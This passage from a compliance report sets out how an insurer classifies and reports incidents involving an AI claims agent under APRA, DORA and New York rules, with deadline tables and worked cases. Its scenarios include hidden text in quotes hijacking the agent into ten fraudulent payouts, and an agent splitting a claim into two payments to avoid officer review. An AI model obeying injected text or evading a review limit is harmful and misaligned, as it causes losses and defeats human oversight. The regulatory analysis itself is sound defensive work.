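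Potential compromises also count as incidents, so this event would be one even if the payment failed. APRA explains that "potential" refers to events, such as a customer complaint, that a firm has to investigate to find out whether a compromise has happened. The insurer therefore doesn't have to establish that the agent was hijacked before treating the event as an incident.

#### An agent that exceeds its instructions

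The agent that splits a valid A$3,600 claim into two payments of A$1,800 is harder to classify. Its permissions allow both payments, but its instructions require an officer to handle anything above A$2,000. If an ordinary program split a claim because of a programming error, most firms would call it a software fault.

The standing instructions are better read as part of what the insurer authorised, so using the payments system in breach of them is unauthorised usage. APRA's definition doesn't require an attacker or any intent. The insurer should record the split payment as an incident, even though it is very unlikely to be serious enough to report. If the agent had opened medical files to find a way around the limit, the case for treating it as an incident would be much stronger.

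#### An honest mistake

Suppose the agent misreads a quote for A$1,400 and pays A$1,900. It had permission to pay and was trying to follow its instructions, so the usage was authorised. However, integrity also includes accuracy, and the claim record now contains a wrong amount. It makes more sense to treat the overpayment as a processing error under CPS 230, for which APRA has a separate operational risk incident form, because a very literal reading of integrity would make every typing error in a regulated firm an information security incident. CPS 230 also sets a 72-hour limit for reporting material operational incidents, so the classification makes little difference to the deadline.

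A mistake that exposes data is an incident, whatever its cause. If the agent emails a medical report to the wrong claimant, for example, the insurer has failed to keep that report confidential.

The respondent who asked APRA to reduce the overlap between CPS 230 and CPS 234 also wanted less duplication in incident management and reporting, but APRA changed neither standard on this point. The insurer should therefore have one team decide which standard applies, so that a disagreement between departments doesn't delay a report.

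### Which incidents to report, and by when

Under APRA's paragraph 35, a firm must report any incident that materially affected, or had the potential to materially affect, the firm or its customers, financially or otherwise. It must also report any incident it has notified to another regulator. According to a footnote, "other regulators" include domestic government agencies, so if the insurer reported a small data leak to Australia's privacy commissioner, it would have to report it to APRA too.

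New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS, 2023) defines a cybersecurity event to include any attempt to "disrupt or misuse" an information system, which would cover a hijacked claims agent. Firms only have to report the more serious events. Big I NY's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from an insurance agents' association, lists three kinds: events that require notice to a government body, events reasonably likely to do material harm to a material part of normal operations, and events in which ransomware reaches a material part of the firm's systems.

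The deadlines differ mainly in when the clock starts.

| Rule | First notice due | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| CPS 234, incident | 72 hours after the firm becomes aware | No fixed schedule |
| CPS 234, control weakness | 10 business days after the firm becomes aware | No fixed schedule |
| DORA, major incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware | 72 hours after the first notice, then a final report within a month |
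| Part 500, incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred | Updates as information changes |

A firm in New York has more time to report an incident than one in Australia, because its deadline runs from "determining" that an incident occurred rather than from "becoming aware" of it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Data Breach Requirements Set Reporting Tone Nationally* quotes the same New York wording. A New York firm could investigate for a day before its 72 hours began, although it would have trouble defending a deliberately slow investigation.

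DORA has the shortest deadline but allows for late discoveries. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), a firm that realises only after 24 hours that an incident is major has four hours from that point to send the first notice. If a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, some firms may wait until noon on the next working day. Banks can't use this extension for the first two reports, and regulators can deny it to other significant firms. The first notice mostly describes the incident and how the firm discovered it. The firm can leave root causes and total losses for the final report.

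CPS 234's 10-day rule applies to a material control weakness that the firm doesn't expect to fix in a timely manner. The firm should judge materiality by the weakness that remains after all its controls are applied. Nobody can yet make a language model completely immune to prompt injection, but that vulnerability may not be material if the payments system reliably limits the loss to a small amount. If testers find that the payments system doesn't enforce the limits, and the fix will take nine months, the insurer should report the weakness.

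### Ten payments over a weekend

Suppose an attacker takes out ten cheap policies and submits a storm claim on each. The attached quotes contain hidden text, and the claims agent pays A$2,000 on each claim, five on Saturday and five on Sunday. Each claim is open and each payment goes to the account on file, so the fixed rules don't stop the payments. At 09:00 on Monday, a claims officer notices that all ten quotes have the same phone number.

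The duty security officer suspends the agent within minutes, and the team follows the rest of the plan. The insurer must then decide whether the incident is material. No sizeable insurer would call the A$20,000 loss material by itself, but under CPS 234 the insurer must also consider what could have happened. The agent could have paid out A$100,000 over the weekend within its daily cap, and it could read a mailbox full of medical and bank details. Until the insurer knows that no data has leaked, it should treat the incident as potentially material.

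If the incident is material, the notice must reach APRA by 09:00 on Thursday. The 72 hours include nights and weekends. APRA expects to hear as soon as possible, even if the insurer doesn't yet have full information, so the insurer should report on Monday or Tuesday and send the details later.

If the insurer's monitoring raised an alert at 14:00 on Saturday that nobody read, the notice could be due earlier, at 14:00 on Tuesday, counting from the alert. CPS 234 doesn't define "aware". The insurer could argue that it became aware when a person understood the problem, but APRA could reply that a firm can't avoid knowledge by leaving its alerts unread. The safest course is to work to the earlier deadline and have someone on duty at weekends.

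Suppose the investigators also find on Wednesday that the claims system can't compare quotes across policies, and that the supplier won't add this feature until the following year. If the weakness is material, the insurer has 10 business days to tell APRA. If there are no public holidays, that deadline is the Wednesday two weeks later. The notice about the ten payments is still due on Thursday.

An insurer under DORA that classified the same incident as major at 15:00 on Monday would have until 19:00 that day to report it. The loss is far below the €100,000 threshold for economic impact in the EU's classification rules, but malicious access to a system that supports a critical service can make an incident major even when the loss is below that threshold. In New York, an insurer that reached its conclusion at 16:00 on Tuesday would have until 16:00 on Friday. It might not have to report, because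 losing A$20,000 wouldn't disrupt its operations and there was no ransomware. It would have to report if the investigators found that customers' data had leaked and another law required the insurer to tell a government body.
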